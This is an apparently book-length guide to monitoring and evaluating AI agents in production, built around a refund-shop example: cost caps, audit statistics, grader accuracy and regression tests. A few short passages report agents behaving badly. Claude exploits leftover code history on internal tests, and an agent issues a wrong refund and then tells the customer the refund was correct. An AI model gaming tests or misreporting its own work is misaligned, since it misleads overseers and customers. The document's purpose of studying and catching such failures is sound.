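An average cost per task can hide how much of the spending comes from a few sessions. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session cost $0.61, but the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more each. Those 43 or so sessions account for at least $7,600 of the roughly $40,400 total, or nearly 19%. An expensive run may also fail. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents can prove that software is correct, Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 on one task without solving it.

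Suppose that 9,900 of version B's weekly runs cost $0.10 each and the other 100 get stuck in a loop and cost $10.10 each. The total is $2,000 and the mean is $0.20, as before, but 1% of the runs account for half the spending. The median is $0.10, and it would still be $0.10 even if each stuck run cost $1,000.

#### Caps, loop detection and alerts

A spending cap limits the cost of each run. Before every model call, the harness adds up what the run has spent, and if the total has reached the limit, it stops the agent and hands the request to an employee. With a cap of $1, the 100 stuck runs would cost $100 instead of $1,010. Even if employees had to handle all 100 requests at $6 each, the shop would save $310 a week.

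A cap that is too low will stop runs that were about to succeed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 coding problems four times. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off, so stopping the most expensive attempts may lose little. But some problems cost far more than others even when the agent works well, so a team should set a separate cap for each type of task.

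The agent's own cost estimate is a poor basis for a cap. Bai and colleagues found that models consistently underestimated the tokens they would need, with a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual use. A trial run is more informative. In Smékal's experiment, one run costing 11 cents predicted a new task's cost under other settings with a median error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial.

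Loop detection can stop a run before it reaches the cap. The harness compares each tool call with earlier ones and stops or warns the agent after several identical calls with identical results. Bai and colleagues found that expensive attempts involved much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Some repetition is legitimate, such as rerunning a test after changing the code, so the detector also has to check whether anything changed between calls.

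Alerts help the team notice problems that affect many runs. If loops spread from 1% to 2% of version B's runs, the median stays at $0.10, the mean rises to $0.30, and the 99th percentile is $10.10. An alert on the 99th percentile, or on the share of spending that comes from the top 1% of runs, would catch the increase. It would not stop a single runaway job, so the shop also needs the cap.

#### What a rise in tokens can reveal

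A sudden rise in tokens per task is often an early sign of a fault, because software counts tokens immediately, while wrong refunds may take weeks to surface. The trace helps narrow down the cause:

| What changed | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More steps, with repeated calls | A tool is failing or returning something the agent can't use |
| The same steps, but more input in each | A tool returns too much text, or someone lengthened the instructions |
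| The same total tokens, but fewer cached | Text near the start now changes on every call, so the cache no longer matches |
| More output in each step | Someone changed the model or its effort setting |
| More tokens for only some requests | Customers are asking for harder things or describing them less clearly |

The effort setting alone can greatly change the cost of a run. Smékal's average rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at the maximum. Replacing a full task description with a brief user story raised costs by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one of the five tasks. Token use can therefore rise without the agent being broken, and it may fall only because the agent has started giving up sooner.

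### Companies that overran their budgets

The best-documented large overruns of 2026 were at Amazon and Uber. Amazon used Claude to match author records with product listings. The job cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which cites the Financial Times. That implies a budget of about $190,000. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, and the deployment failed. Two other projects overran by $541,000 and $134,000, and TechSpot reports that the smaller overrun took more than two weeks to catch.

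The matching job may have been closer to bulk processing than to an agent, but the same thing can happen with agents. A misconfigured AI job can keep running and adding to a month-end bill, whereas ordinary software with a bug often crashes. Amazon called the cases isolated examples, and its engineers are building automatic limits on what a project can spend. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the head of the software company Maxio discovered a weekend's waste by chance while out at dinner.

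Uber encouraged employees to use AI tools, even ranking engineers by how much they used them, and heavy use across the company exhausted its 2026 AI budget within the first few months of the year. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limit protects the budget, but it treats a developer doing valuable work the same as one whose agent is stuck in a loop.

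In August, Uber's technology chief said that the company had lowered its cost per token by improving caching, changing default models and showing engineers what they spent. Four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. Rogelberg notes that the technology chief did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing overall. A lower cost per token also does not show that a finished task became cheaper. In May, Uber's president had said that the link between AI use and more useful features "is not there yet".

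### Putting a price on human attention

The time developers spend checking an agent's work can easily cost more than its tokens. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites an Anthropic figure of about $13 per developer per active day for Claude Code. If a developer costs an employer $100 an hour, eight minutes of checking costs about as much as a day's tokens. El-Ramly proposes adding up the costs of the model, human oversight and infrastructure, but has not yet tested the proposal on real projects.

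Staff time is the obvious basis for a price, and the shop's $6 pays for ten minutes at $36 an hour. This is too low when the queue is full, because taking one request may leave a riskier one waiting. A price based on wages also leaves out the strain of frequent interruptions and of being responsible for the agent's decisions.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, try to include these burdens in an Agentic Oversight Index (AOI), which they proposed in November for personal agents:

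AOI = *U* − λ*P*

*U* is the value the agent delivers minus its operating cost, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *P* is the human effort needed to oversee the agent, divided by the effort of doing the task without the agent. A *P* above 1 means the agent creates more work than it saves. In one suggested version, effort is a weighted sum of how often people intervene, how long they supervise, how hard their decisions are and how much responsibility they bear. The weight λ sets how much each unit of *P* lowers the score.

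The index subtracts effort instead of dividing by it. Division would give an enormous score to an agent that needed almost no oversight, and it would move a harmful agent's negative score closer to zero as the agent required more effort.

The main objection is that λ is arbitrary. Suppose *P* is the share of requests that employees handle, version A has *U* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2, and version B has *U* = 0.35 and *P* = 0.1. A scores higher when λ = 1 (0.30 against 0.25), but B scores higher when λ = 2 (0.15 against 0.10). The paper requires only that λ be positive and leaves the weights inside *P* open, so a company could choose values that favour its own agent.

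A price in dollars is also partly a judgment, but people can compare it with wages and see how much it would have to change to alter the decision. When an error costs $25, version B has the lower total cost only if an escalation costs more than $18, three times the shop's estimate.

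## Estimating failure rates and noticing change

The refund shop's employees already read many runs, but mostly the ones that the agent escalated or that customers wrote back about, which are a poor guide to the rest. Version A closes 8,000 requests in a week, and its true failure rate is 7.5%. Of those requests, 340 lead to a further contact, and 240 of those 340 refunds are wrong. Someone who read only these 340 cases would estimate the failure rate at 71%, or at 3% (240 / 8,000) if they also assumed that every unread refund was right.

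If employees check only the runs that an automatic grader flags, they never see the wrong closures it missed, so it appears to catch them all. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients usually have a biopsy only after a positive screening test, so the illnesses the test missed rarely reach the records, and the test seems to detect a larger share of illnesses than it does.

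### Auditing a share of every group

The remedy is to audit a random sample from every group of runs, including those that look fine, and to weight each result by the size of its group. Suppose employees audit 100 of the requests that led to a further contact and 300 of the others:

| Group | Closures | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer came back | 340 | 100 | 71 | about 240 |
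| Customer did not come back | 7,660 | 300 | 14 | about 360 |
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 85 | about 600 |

Dividing 85 by 400 would give a failure rate of 21%, which is too high because returning customers make up a quarter of the audit but only 4% of closures. The shop can correct for this by counting each audited request in the first group as 3.4 closures and each one in the second as about 25.5. The estimate is then 600 / 8,000, or 7.5%. To include the errors the agent would have made on escalated requests, the shop can add those requests as a third group, since employees already check all of them.

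For a simple random audit, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of audited runs. For the audit of 400 closures described earlier, which found 7.5% wrong, this is 1.96 × √(0.075 × 0.925 / 400) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, and 1,600 audits at ten minutes each would take 267 hours. Comparing two versions can take more still.

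The formula fails when an audit finds nothing wrong, because it then gives a margin of zero. The shop can instead find the highest error rate that would still give a clean audit a 5% chance. If the rate is *p*, all 400 refunds are right with probability (1 − *p*)^400, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of refunds audited gives approximately the same rate. After a clean audit of 400 refunds, version A could still be making up to 60 wrong refunds a week.

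### Searching for rare failures

If version A sent eight refunds a week to the wrong customer's card, a random audit of 400 closures would miss all eight about two times in three. *AI Evals*, a guide for product teams, recommends a targeted search for failures this rare, using signals such as retries, unusually long traces or a particular sequence of tool calls. The shop could search for refunds sent to a card other than the one on the order.

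If that search returns 200 refunds and employees find six of the eight failures among them, the team has six cases to study but no failure rate. The team can't simply add these 200 refunds to a random sample of 400 from the other 7,800, because each refund in the sample represents 19.5 refunds, while each of the 200 represents only itself. If the random sample contains no misdirected refunds, the week's total number of misdirected refunds is probably between six and about 64.

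A targeted search also finds only the kinds of failure someone already suspects, so *AI Evals* advises teams to include some random traces in every batch they review.

### How accurate model graders are

A model grader can score all 8,000 closures at a fraction of the cost of a human audit, but its accuracy varies a lot. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 931 runs by agents that operate smartphones. Across six grading methods and five models, the graders matched the final human label on 76% to 91% of runs. Pairs of people agreed on 88.4% before discussing their differences, so some runs were hard for anyone to judge.

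The direction of the errors depended on the grader's model. Among the runs that at least four of five methods misjudged, GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes (30 of 48), while Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly accepted failures (71 of 78). Changing the grader's model may therefore change the measured failure rate even if the agent stays the same.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested graders on 292 runs by web agents, 32% of which experts had judged successful. Graders based on general language models passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, and 77% to 89% of the runs they passed were successful. These figures imply that the estimated success rate from any of these graders would have been at most 27%. Kev-4B, a small model built for such decisions, passed 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it passed were successful, which implies an estimated success rate of 43%.

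Some results are much better. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a grader and a person agreed on 97 of 100 runs by phone agents. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That check covered only 73 subgoals from 20 runs and counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In both studies the grader judged separate, specific criteria, which is probably easier than deciding whether a whole run went well. *AI Evals* also recommends a separate grader for each type of failure, and ordinary code wherever a rule is enough to decide.

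*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is the closest test to the refund shop. Mohammadi simulated a support desk that issues refunds, generated 100 correct runs, and inserted single faults to make 300 faulty ones. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Some faults, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The model flagged each run with such a fault exactly as often as the correct run it was made from, so it did not detect these faults.

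When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. It still caught only nine of 50 invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. A checker with eight fixed rules caught every fault in four of the six fault types.

Inserted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk, the rules found 13 faulty runs out of 60, and the step-by-step grader flagged only six of those. The grader raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that sample is too small to rely on. Mohammadi calculates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, using a slightly stricter method than the 3/*n* shortcut. At that rate, almost half of the grader's flags would be false alarms if 5% of live runs were faulty.

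### Correcting for the grader's errors

Suppose the shop's grader catches 80% of wrong closures (its sensitivity) and flags 5% of right ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 480 of version A's 600 wrong closures and 370 of the 7,400 right ones. With 850 flags in total, the failure rate appears to be 10.6% instead of 7.5%.

The shop can work backwards from the observed rate. If *r* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the grader flags

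observed rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, first published in 1978:

*r* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For version A, the formula gives (10.625% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 7.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this formula as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

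Without the correction, grader errors can make the difference between versions look smaller than it is. Version B's true failure rate is 1,400 / 9,000, or 15.6%, but the uncorrected rate from this grader would be 16.7%. The gap between the versions would appear to be six percentage points instead of eight. With these error rates, the grader overstates any failure rate below 20% and understates any rate above it.

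The correction needs good estimates of *s* and *f*, which have to come from closures that both people and the grader have judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both estimates. If the shop estimates them from an audit of 400 closures, of which 30 are wrong, the margin on the corrected rate is about 3.2 points. The audit alone gives a narrower margin of 2.6 points, so the grader adds nothing in the first week. It can help later, when the shop grades new closures without repeating the audit. The paper shows that the correction stays valid when the share of wrong closures changes, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same.

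A new version of the agent can easily change the grader's error rates. Suppose version B writes more confident messages, and the grader catches only 40% of its wrong closures. The grader would flag 10.4% of B's closures, and correcting that with the error rates measured on version A would give an estimated failure rate of 7.3%. B would look slightly better than A, although it fails twice as often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal of this kind, which occurred when the same grader error rates were used for two models answering biology questions. The shop should therefore measure the grader's errors separately on each version.

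### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same audit. Suppose employees check 400 random closures and find 34 wrong, or 8.5%. The grader flags 12% of those 400 but only 10.6% of all 8,000. The audit seems to have drawn more suspicious requests than usual by chance, so 8.5% is probably too high. The method adjusts for this:

estimate = human rate in the audit + λ × (grader's rate on all runs − grader's rate in the audit)

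The weight λ sets how much the grader's figures count. In PPI++, the version Fiedler describes, software chooses the λ that minimizes the margin of error. For this grader, that λ is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 8.5% + 0.55 × (10.6% − 12%) = 7.7%. The margin shrinks from about 2.6 points to 2.0. Reaching 2.0 without the grader would take nearly 700 human audits.

If the grader is useless, λ falls to around zero and the shop is left with the estimate from its ordinary audit. In Fiedler's simulations, this method degraded less than the Rogan–Gladen correction as the grader got worse. But it needs a random audit of the same traffic whose failure rate is being estimated, so last month's audit won't do if the requests have changed since.

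### Baselines and control limits

To notice a change, the shop needs a baseline, meaning the usual value of a measure and how much it varies when nothing is wrong. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) recommends setting alert thresholds during a "quiet period" of normal operation. Control limits are commonly set three standard errors above and below the baseline, where one standard error is the square root in the margin formula. For a weekly audit of 400 closures with a baseline failure rate of 7.5%, the limits are about 3.5% and 11.5%. If the true failure rate rose to 10%, the audit would cross the upper limit in only about one week in six.

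A weaker measure that covers every run can show a change sooner. Version A's return rate is 340 / 8,000, or 4.25%, and its upper limit is about 4.9%. If customers kept coming back after wrong and right refunds at the same rates as before, a failure rate of 10% would raise the return rate to 5.2%. That is above the limit, so the shop can run a larger audit to find out whether refunds got worse. These limits allow only for chance, so they need to be wider if sales and holidays make normal weeks vary more.

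Some systems update the baseline as new data arrives. Shukla's method uses a weighted average in which the latest value counts for 25% and the previous average for 75%, and it also checks for unusual combinations of measures. In simulations, its false alarm rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed thresholds. However, a moving baseline can hide a slow decline. If the failure rate rises by 0.25 percentage points every week, it will be five points higher after 20 weeks, but this average will never be more than 0.75 points behind it. Keeping a fixed baseline as well avoids this problem.

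### When harder tasks arrive

Like an intervention rate, a completion rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose version A correctly closes 80% of ordinary returns and 50% of requests about damaged or missing parcels. After the holidays, the second kind doubles:

| Week | Ordinary returns | Damaged or missing parcels | Overall | At the baseline mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,400 of 8,000 (80%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 74% | 74% |
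| After the holidays | 4,800 of 6,000 (80%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 68% | 74% |
| A quiet week in spring | 7,020 of 9,000 (78%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 74.7% | 71.4% |

The completion rate falls by six points after the holidays, although the agent does as well as before on both kinds of request. In spring the agent does worse on both, yet the overall rate is slightly above the baseline. The last column removes the effect of changes in the mix of requests by applying each week's two rates to the baseline mix of 80% ordinary returns and 20% problem parcels.

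The shop should sort requests by what the customer asked for, not by what the agent did with them. If it counted every long run as "difficult", an agent that started getting stuck on easy requests would appear to be receiving harder ones. Sorting requests this way can still miss changes within a category, such as a rise in parcels with several damaged items.

Late data can look like a change too, because the newest week's customers have had less time to come back. If the shop can't wait the full seven days, it can use the same shorter window for every week, for example by counting only returns within two days of each closure. It should also compare the number of traces with the number of requests, because if runs that crash never send a trace, more crashes could make the recorded failure rate fall.

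### Too many alerts

Watching more measures produces more false alarms. If chance pushes each of 20 independent measures past its limits on 5% of days, at least one alert will go off on 64% of days. Setting the limits at three standard errors reduces that to about 5%. But if the shop breaks each measure down by ten types of request, it has 200 charts, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 42% a day. Employees who keep finding nothing wrong will start to ignore the alerts.

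The shop can reserve urgent alerts for a few measures and review the others weekly. *AI Evals* suggests investigating when the lower end of a measure's confidence interval crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, an audit that finds 48 failures in 400 would not trigger an alert, because the interval runs from 8.8% to 15.2%. This rule is too slow for severe failures such as a refund to the wrong customer's card, where a single case is reason enough to investigate.

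### Agents that watch logs

Agents can study 200 charts all day, which employees cannot do. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rebuilt its system for storing and merging code as merges grew from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. Engineers assigned a separate Claude agent, called a "superfan", to each component to read its logs and measurements and look for anything strange. They kept their ordinary alerts but report that the agents can detect subtler and newer kinds of problem.

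In *Agentic Monitoring*, an essay prompted by that account, Congdon (2026) argues against relying on an agent for all the monitoring. In Congdon's prototype, an agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries out the plan, and an agent investigates whatever the software flags. Congdon found that this gave cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens than an agent working alone. The prototype concentrates on the period after a release or a change of settings, when new faults are most likely. For the refund agent, the plan might have software check every refund against the prices of the returned items, and do so for a day after any change to the order tool.

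Finding the cause is harder than noticing the problem. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) rates models very highly at reading logs but warns that they still confuse correlation with causation. An agent might blame wrong refunds on a courier the shop began using that morning, when the real cause was a change to the order tool an hour earlier.

Like other graders, agents that watch logs raise false alarms and miss real faults. An agent that checks 50 charts every hour makes 1,200 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 12 false reports a day. As with human reviewers, the team can find out what the agent misses by planting known faults, in this case in a copy of the logs.

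## Turning a failed run into a test case

When the shop finds a wrong refund, it needs to store the case as a test, because a later version of the agent could make the same error. Ordinary software tests rarely catch this kind of error. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent whose developers maintain more than 300 automated tests. None of the tests measured how well the agent did coding tasks, and releases that made it worse passed the checks and reached users.

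Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small set to detect. This section reuses the example of the customer who returned a $30 toaster and was refunded the full $75 for the order. The shop's figures are invented.

### Finding the run and its first mistake

The shop will probably find this run through an audit or a rule that compares refunds with returned goods, not through a complaint. Where users do notice failures, it helps to ask them promptly. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, got noticeably more feedback on the agents its customers build after it began asking "Did this run do what you expected?" as soon as an agent finished (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025, *Turning Fails into Features*). It also has a language model group signs of frustration, such as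 a user rephrasing a request, into a weekly report. Wilinski and Balocco recommend a tool that turns any interesting run into a test with one click. Turning runs into tests is much easier if the trace stores data in the same form the agent received it.

The trace of the toaster refund is short:

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order | Kettle and toaster, total $75 |
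| 2 | Checked the warehouse | Toaster received |
| 3 | Issued a refund of $75 | Payment accepted |
| 4 | Told the customer that the refund was correct | No reply |

The message in step 4 is false only because of what happened in step 3. *AI Evals* advises reviewers to note the first failure in a trace, since later ones often follow from it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that in software tasks, agents took a wrong step 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

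Rahman and colleagues judge each step by what the agent knew at the time. By that standard, the first mistake is step 3, because the agent had no price for the toaster and should have asked for one or escalated. The order tool contributed to the mistake by leaving out the item prices in step 1. The team could change the tool, tell the agent to escalate when a price is missing, or both.

An engineer can check the diagnosis by changing one thing at a time. If the engineer adds the item prices to the reply in step 1, reruns the agent from there and gets a $30 refund, the missing prices were enough to cause the error.

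### Locating the mistake automatically

A person can read four steps in a minute, but some coding runs have more than a hundred. Several research groups have tested whether models can find the faulty step instead. The table gives the best result for each type of run. An answer counted only if it named the exact step human annotators had chosen.

| Type of failed run | Average steps | Exact step found | Source |
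|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of biological data | 10 | 63.2% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Customer service | 29 | 52.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Work in a computer terminal | 33 | 32.3% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Fixing software | 28 | 26.8% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Longer software tasks | 120 | 24.4% | Qi and colleagues |

The customer service and longer software results come from *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that tracks each error and checks whether the agent later repaired it. On customer service runs, the system barely beat a plain prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 52.5%. On the longer software tasks, the system found 24.4% and the plain prompt 17.4%. Length is only part of the difficulty, since the customer service runs were about as long as the ordinary software runs but much easier to diagnose.

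Most errors in a failed run do not cause the failure. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 errors per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the decisive one in each run. Some failures have no single decisive error. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of the failed runs in their study. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that human labels for individual steps are costly and often ambiguous, so a model's answer may sometimes be defensible even when it doesn't match the label.

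An estimate that lands close to the first mistake still helps someone reading a long trace. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in about half of the software and terminal runs. All four proprietary models that Rahman and colleagues tested now have successors, which may do better. A small model trained specifically for the task located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general models.

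More information about the failure may help too. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's complaint and traces the error backwards. It improved accuracy on two public sets of failed runs by 37% and 14% relative to the best earlier method on each, though it had to build a substitute complaint from the task's failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) first picks out the step where the error likely occurred, then classifies the error from that part of the trace alone. This raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 69.3% to 77.5%, though on errors that researchers had inserted.

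Wilinski and Balocco use models in a similar way at Zapier. Even when the model gets the root cause wrong, its explanation often helps an engineer find an odd step in the run. That is a reasonable use for a tool that is wrong this often, as long as a person confirms the cause before anyone writes a test for it.

### Grouping similar failures

Before writing the test, the team should find out whether the toaster refund was a one-off. *AI Evals* suggests writing free-form notes on each failed run and then sorting the notes into named groups. The names have to be specific enough that the team knows what to test, such as "refunded the whole order for a partial return". *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, a practitioner's guide, warns against vague labels such as "reasoning issue".

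The shop's earlier audit found 85 wrong refunds, 71 among customers who came back and 14 among those who did not. Suppose they fall into four groups:

| Failure | Found, customer came back | Found, customer did not | Estimated per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order refunded for a partial return | 4 | 8 | about 220 |
| Refund too small | 47 | 2 | about 210 |
| Store credit instead of a card refund, or the reverse | 20 | 1 | about 95 |
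| Refund paid before the return arrived | 0 | 3 | about 75 |

The last column weights the two groups of customers by size, as before. Partial returns make up only 12 of the 85 failures found, but probably more than a third of all failures that occur. The estimate is rough because it depends mostly on eight cases, and the true number could be from about 100 to 400.

The guide recommends storing one representative test per group, with links to the other traces. If the team adds every failed run, the set fills up with near-copies that test the same thing and cost money to run. If a failure comes back in live use after its test has passed, the test was too narrow and the team should broaden it.

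### Rebuilding the case

#### Shortening the conversation

The real customer may have asked about delivery times and complained about the packaging before mentioning the toaster. The engineer removes one message at a time, reruns the agent, and leaves that message out if the agent still refunds $75. The test might end up with a single message: "I sent back the toaster, please refund me."

The order must keep both items. If it contained only a toaster, the order total would equal the correct refund, and the agent would pass. Some failures also depend on the conversation, such as when an agent forgets something the customer said earlier. For these, *AI Evals* recommends keeping the real conversation up to just before the failure and letting the agent continue from there.

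#### Restoring the records

By the time an engineer reads the trace, the shop's database already shows the customer's $75 refund. An agent tested on those records would see the refund and refuse to pay another, so the test would pass for the wrong reason. The engineer has to restore the order, warehouse and payment records to their state just before step 3, or before step 1 if the test covers the whole run. The test also needs a fixed date, or the return deadline will have passed when the team runs the test next year.

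Every attempt should start from its own clean copy. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history left by earlier attempts. Restoring state can take a lot of work when an agent operates large systems. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a report on a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes a startup whose agent repairs server clusters. The practical answer was to build a simulated cluster, fill it with realistic data, and add a way to rewind it to a known moment.

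#### Recording or simulating the tools

A test must not pay real customers, so it needs a substitute for the agent's tools. The simplest substitute is the reply stored in the trace. If the agent checks what has arrived at the warehouse, the test returns the recorded reply, "toaster received".

Recorded replies can also hide the repair. The team is changing the order tool, so if the test keeps returning that tool's old reply, the agent will never see an item price, however good the new tool is. The test therefore has to run the new order tool on the copied order and use recordings only for the other tools. *Chronicle* (2026) calls this cut-point replay, because the engineer chooses which parts to run again and which to replay from the recording. Its benchmark covers only six recorded failures, but the tests flagged every unrepaired version, accepted the repairs, and caught deliberately damaged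 repairs that a test using only recordings could not catch.

A recording contains no response for a call that the new version makes but the old one never did, such as looking up the toaster in the product catalogue. Zapier therefore builds synthetic copies of users' environments for tests that let the agent work freely to the end. These give more realistic results but take longer to set up, and some runs last up to an hour.

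#### Removing personal data

A test that many engineers can open should not contain the customer's name, address or card number. The team can replace these with invented ones, but it should keep the prices, dates and order structure. *AI Evals* warns that redaction tools miss things and that edits can remove the behaviour under test. If the original failure depended on an apostrophe in the customer's surname, for example, changing the name to "Smith" would make the failure disappear. Rerunning the old version of the agent on the edited test will show whether it still fails.

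### Grading the outcome or the path

The toaster test needs a rule for passing. After the run, an outcome grader checks that the payment ledger shows one new refund, of $30, to the original card. A path grader checks the steps and might require the agent to look up the order, check the warehouse, issue the refund and write to the customer, in that sequence.

The path grader would reject a version that checks the warehouse first, even though the customer gets the same $30. Zapier ran into this problem when stronger models scored worse than older ones on its internal tests. Most of the tests checked the next step in a recorded run, and the recordings came from the existing model. Wilinski and Balocco concluded that the tests penalised other valid ways of reaching the same goal. They still use narrow tests to fix specific failures but prefer to compare models on whole runs.

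Anthropic also advises grading what the agent produced, but this check can miss serious errors. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* describes a refund agent that pays the right amount without verifying the customer's identity, so it would also pay someone impersonating the customer. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their audit of agent runs, 75% were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved.

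A sensible compromise is to grade the outcome and add only the rules about the agent's steps that the shop would enforce on an employee, such as verifying identity before paying. This would leave out a rule that the agent must look up the order before checking the warehouse.

Outcome graders can be too strict as well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considered the result better for the customer. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution to find such mistakes. This is a known correct result that must pass every grader. If two experts would disagree about whether a run should pass, the task needs revising.

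### Defects in the test set-up

Even after these checks, a score can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Buleandra tested a newer model as a data analyst, and it appeared to beat its predecessor by nine percentage points. Before passing the result on to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database returns. These clauses happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize, which sells tools for inspecting such transcripts, does not give the corrected figure.

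Defects in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because the harness also changed, the fixes may not account for the whole increase. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is probably broken.

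### Cases where the agent should hold back

If a test set contains only cases of overpayment, and the tests check only that the agent doesn't pay too much, an agent that refuses every refund would pass. Even if the tests check for exact amounts, a set containing only partial returns would not reveal an agent that had begun to underpay customers who return everything.

Each test should therefore come with neighbouring cases that call for different behaviour:

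| What the warehouse received | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The toaster | Refund $30 |
| The kettle and the toaster | Refund $75 |
| Nothing | No refund yet |
| An item that is not on the order | Escalate to an employee |

While teaching Claude when to search the web, Anthropic tested it on questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, and on questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searched for everything. The team needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

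### How many runs a test needs

The last step is to confirm that the old version fails the test and the repaired one passes. This is fairly simple for the toaster, because the old version will probably fail every time. Other failures happen only in some runs. For example, in 30% of runs on one stored request, the old version might refund a return before the item has arrived.

If a version fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.3, the old version has a 5.8% chance of passing eight in a row and a 4.0% chance of passing nine, so the team needs nine runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A repaired version that is no better than the old one would also pass nine in a row about 4% of the time.

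Nine passes are good evidence that the new version fails less than 30% of the time, but weak evidence that it never fails. The table shows how often versions with different true failure rates would pass under four rules:

| Rule for passing | Fails 30% of runs | Fails 10% of runs | Fails 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, no failures | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| 9 runs, no failures | 4% | 39% | 83% |
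| 20 runs, at most one failure | 0.8% | 39% | 94% |
| 59 runs, no failures | almost never | 0.2% | 30% |

The 59-run rule can show that the failure rate is below about 5%, but it also rejects most versions that fail only 2% of the time. For ordinary refund errors, the shop might choose 20 runs with one failure allowed, which costs $8 at version A's price of $0.40 a run. The shop should choose the rule before seeing the results. If an engineer reruns a failed test once and accepts a pass, a version that fails 30% of the time passes 91% of the time.

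Published scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. A programmer who can check several proposed solutions may care about the first figure. The second is more relevant to a shop whose agent issues refunds, because each customer gets one run and a wrong refund goes out before anyone can try again.

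### A working feedback loop at Airbnb

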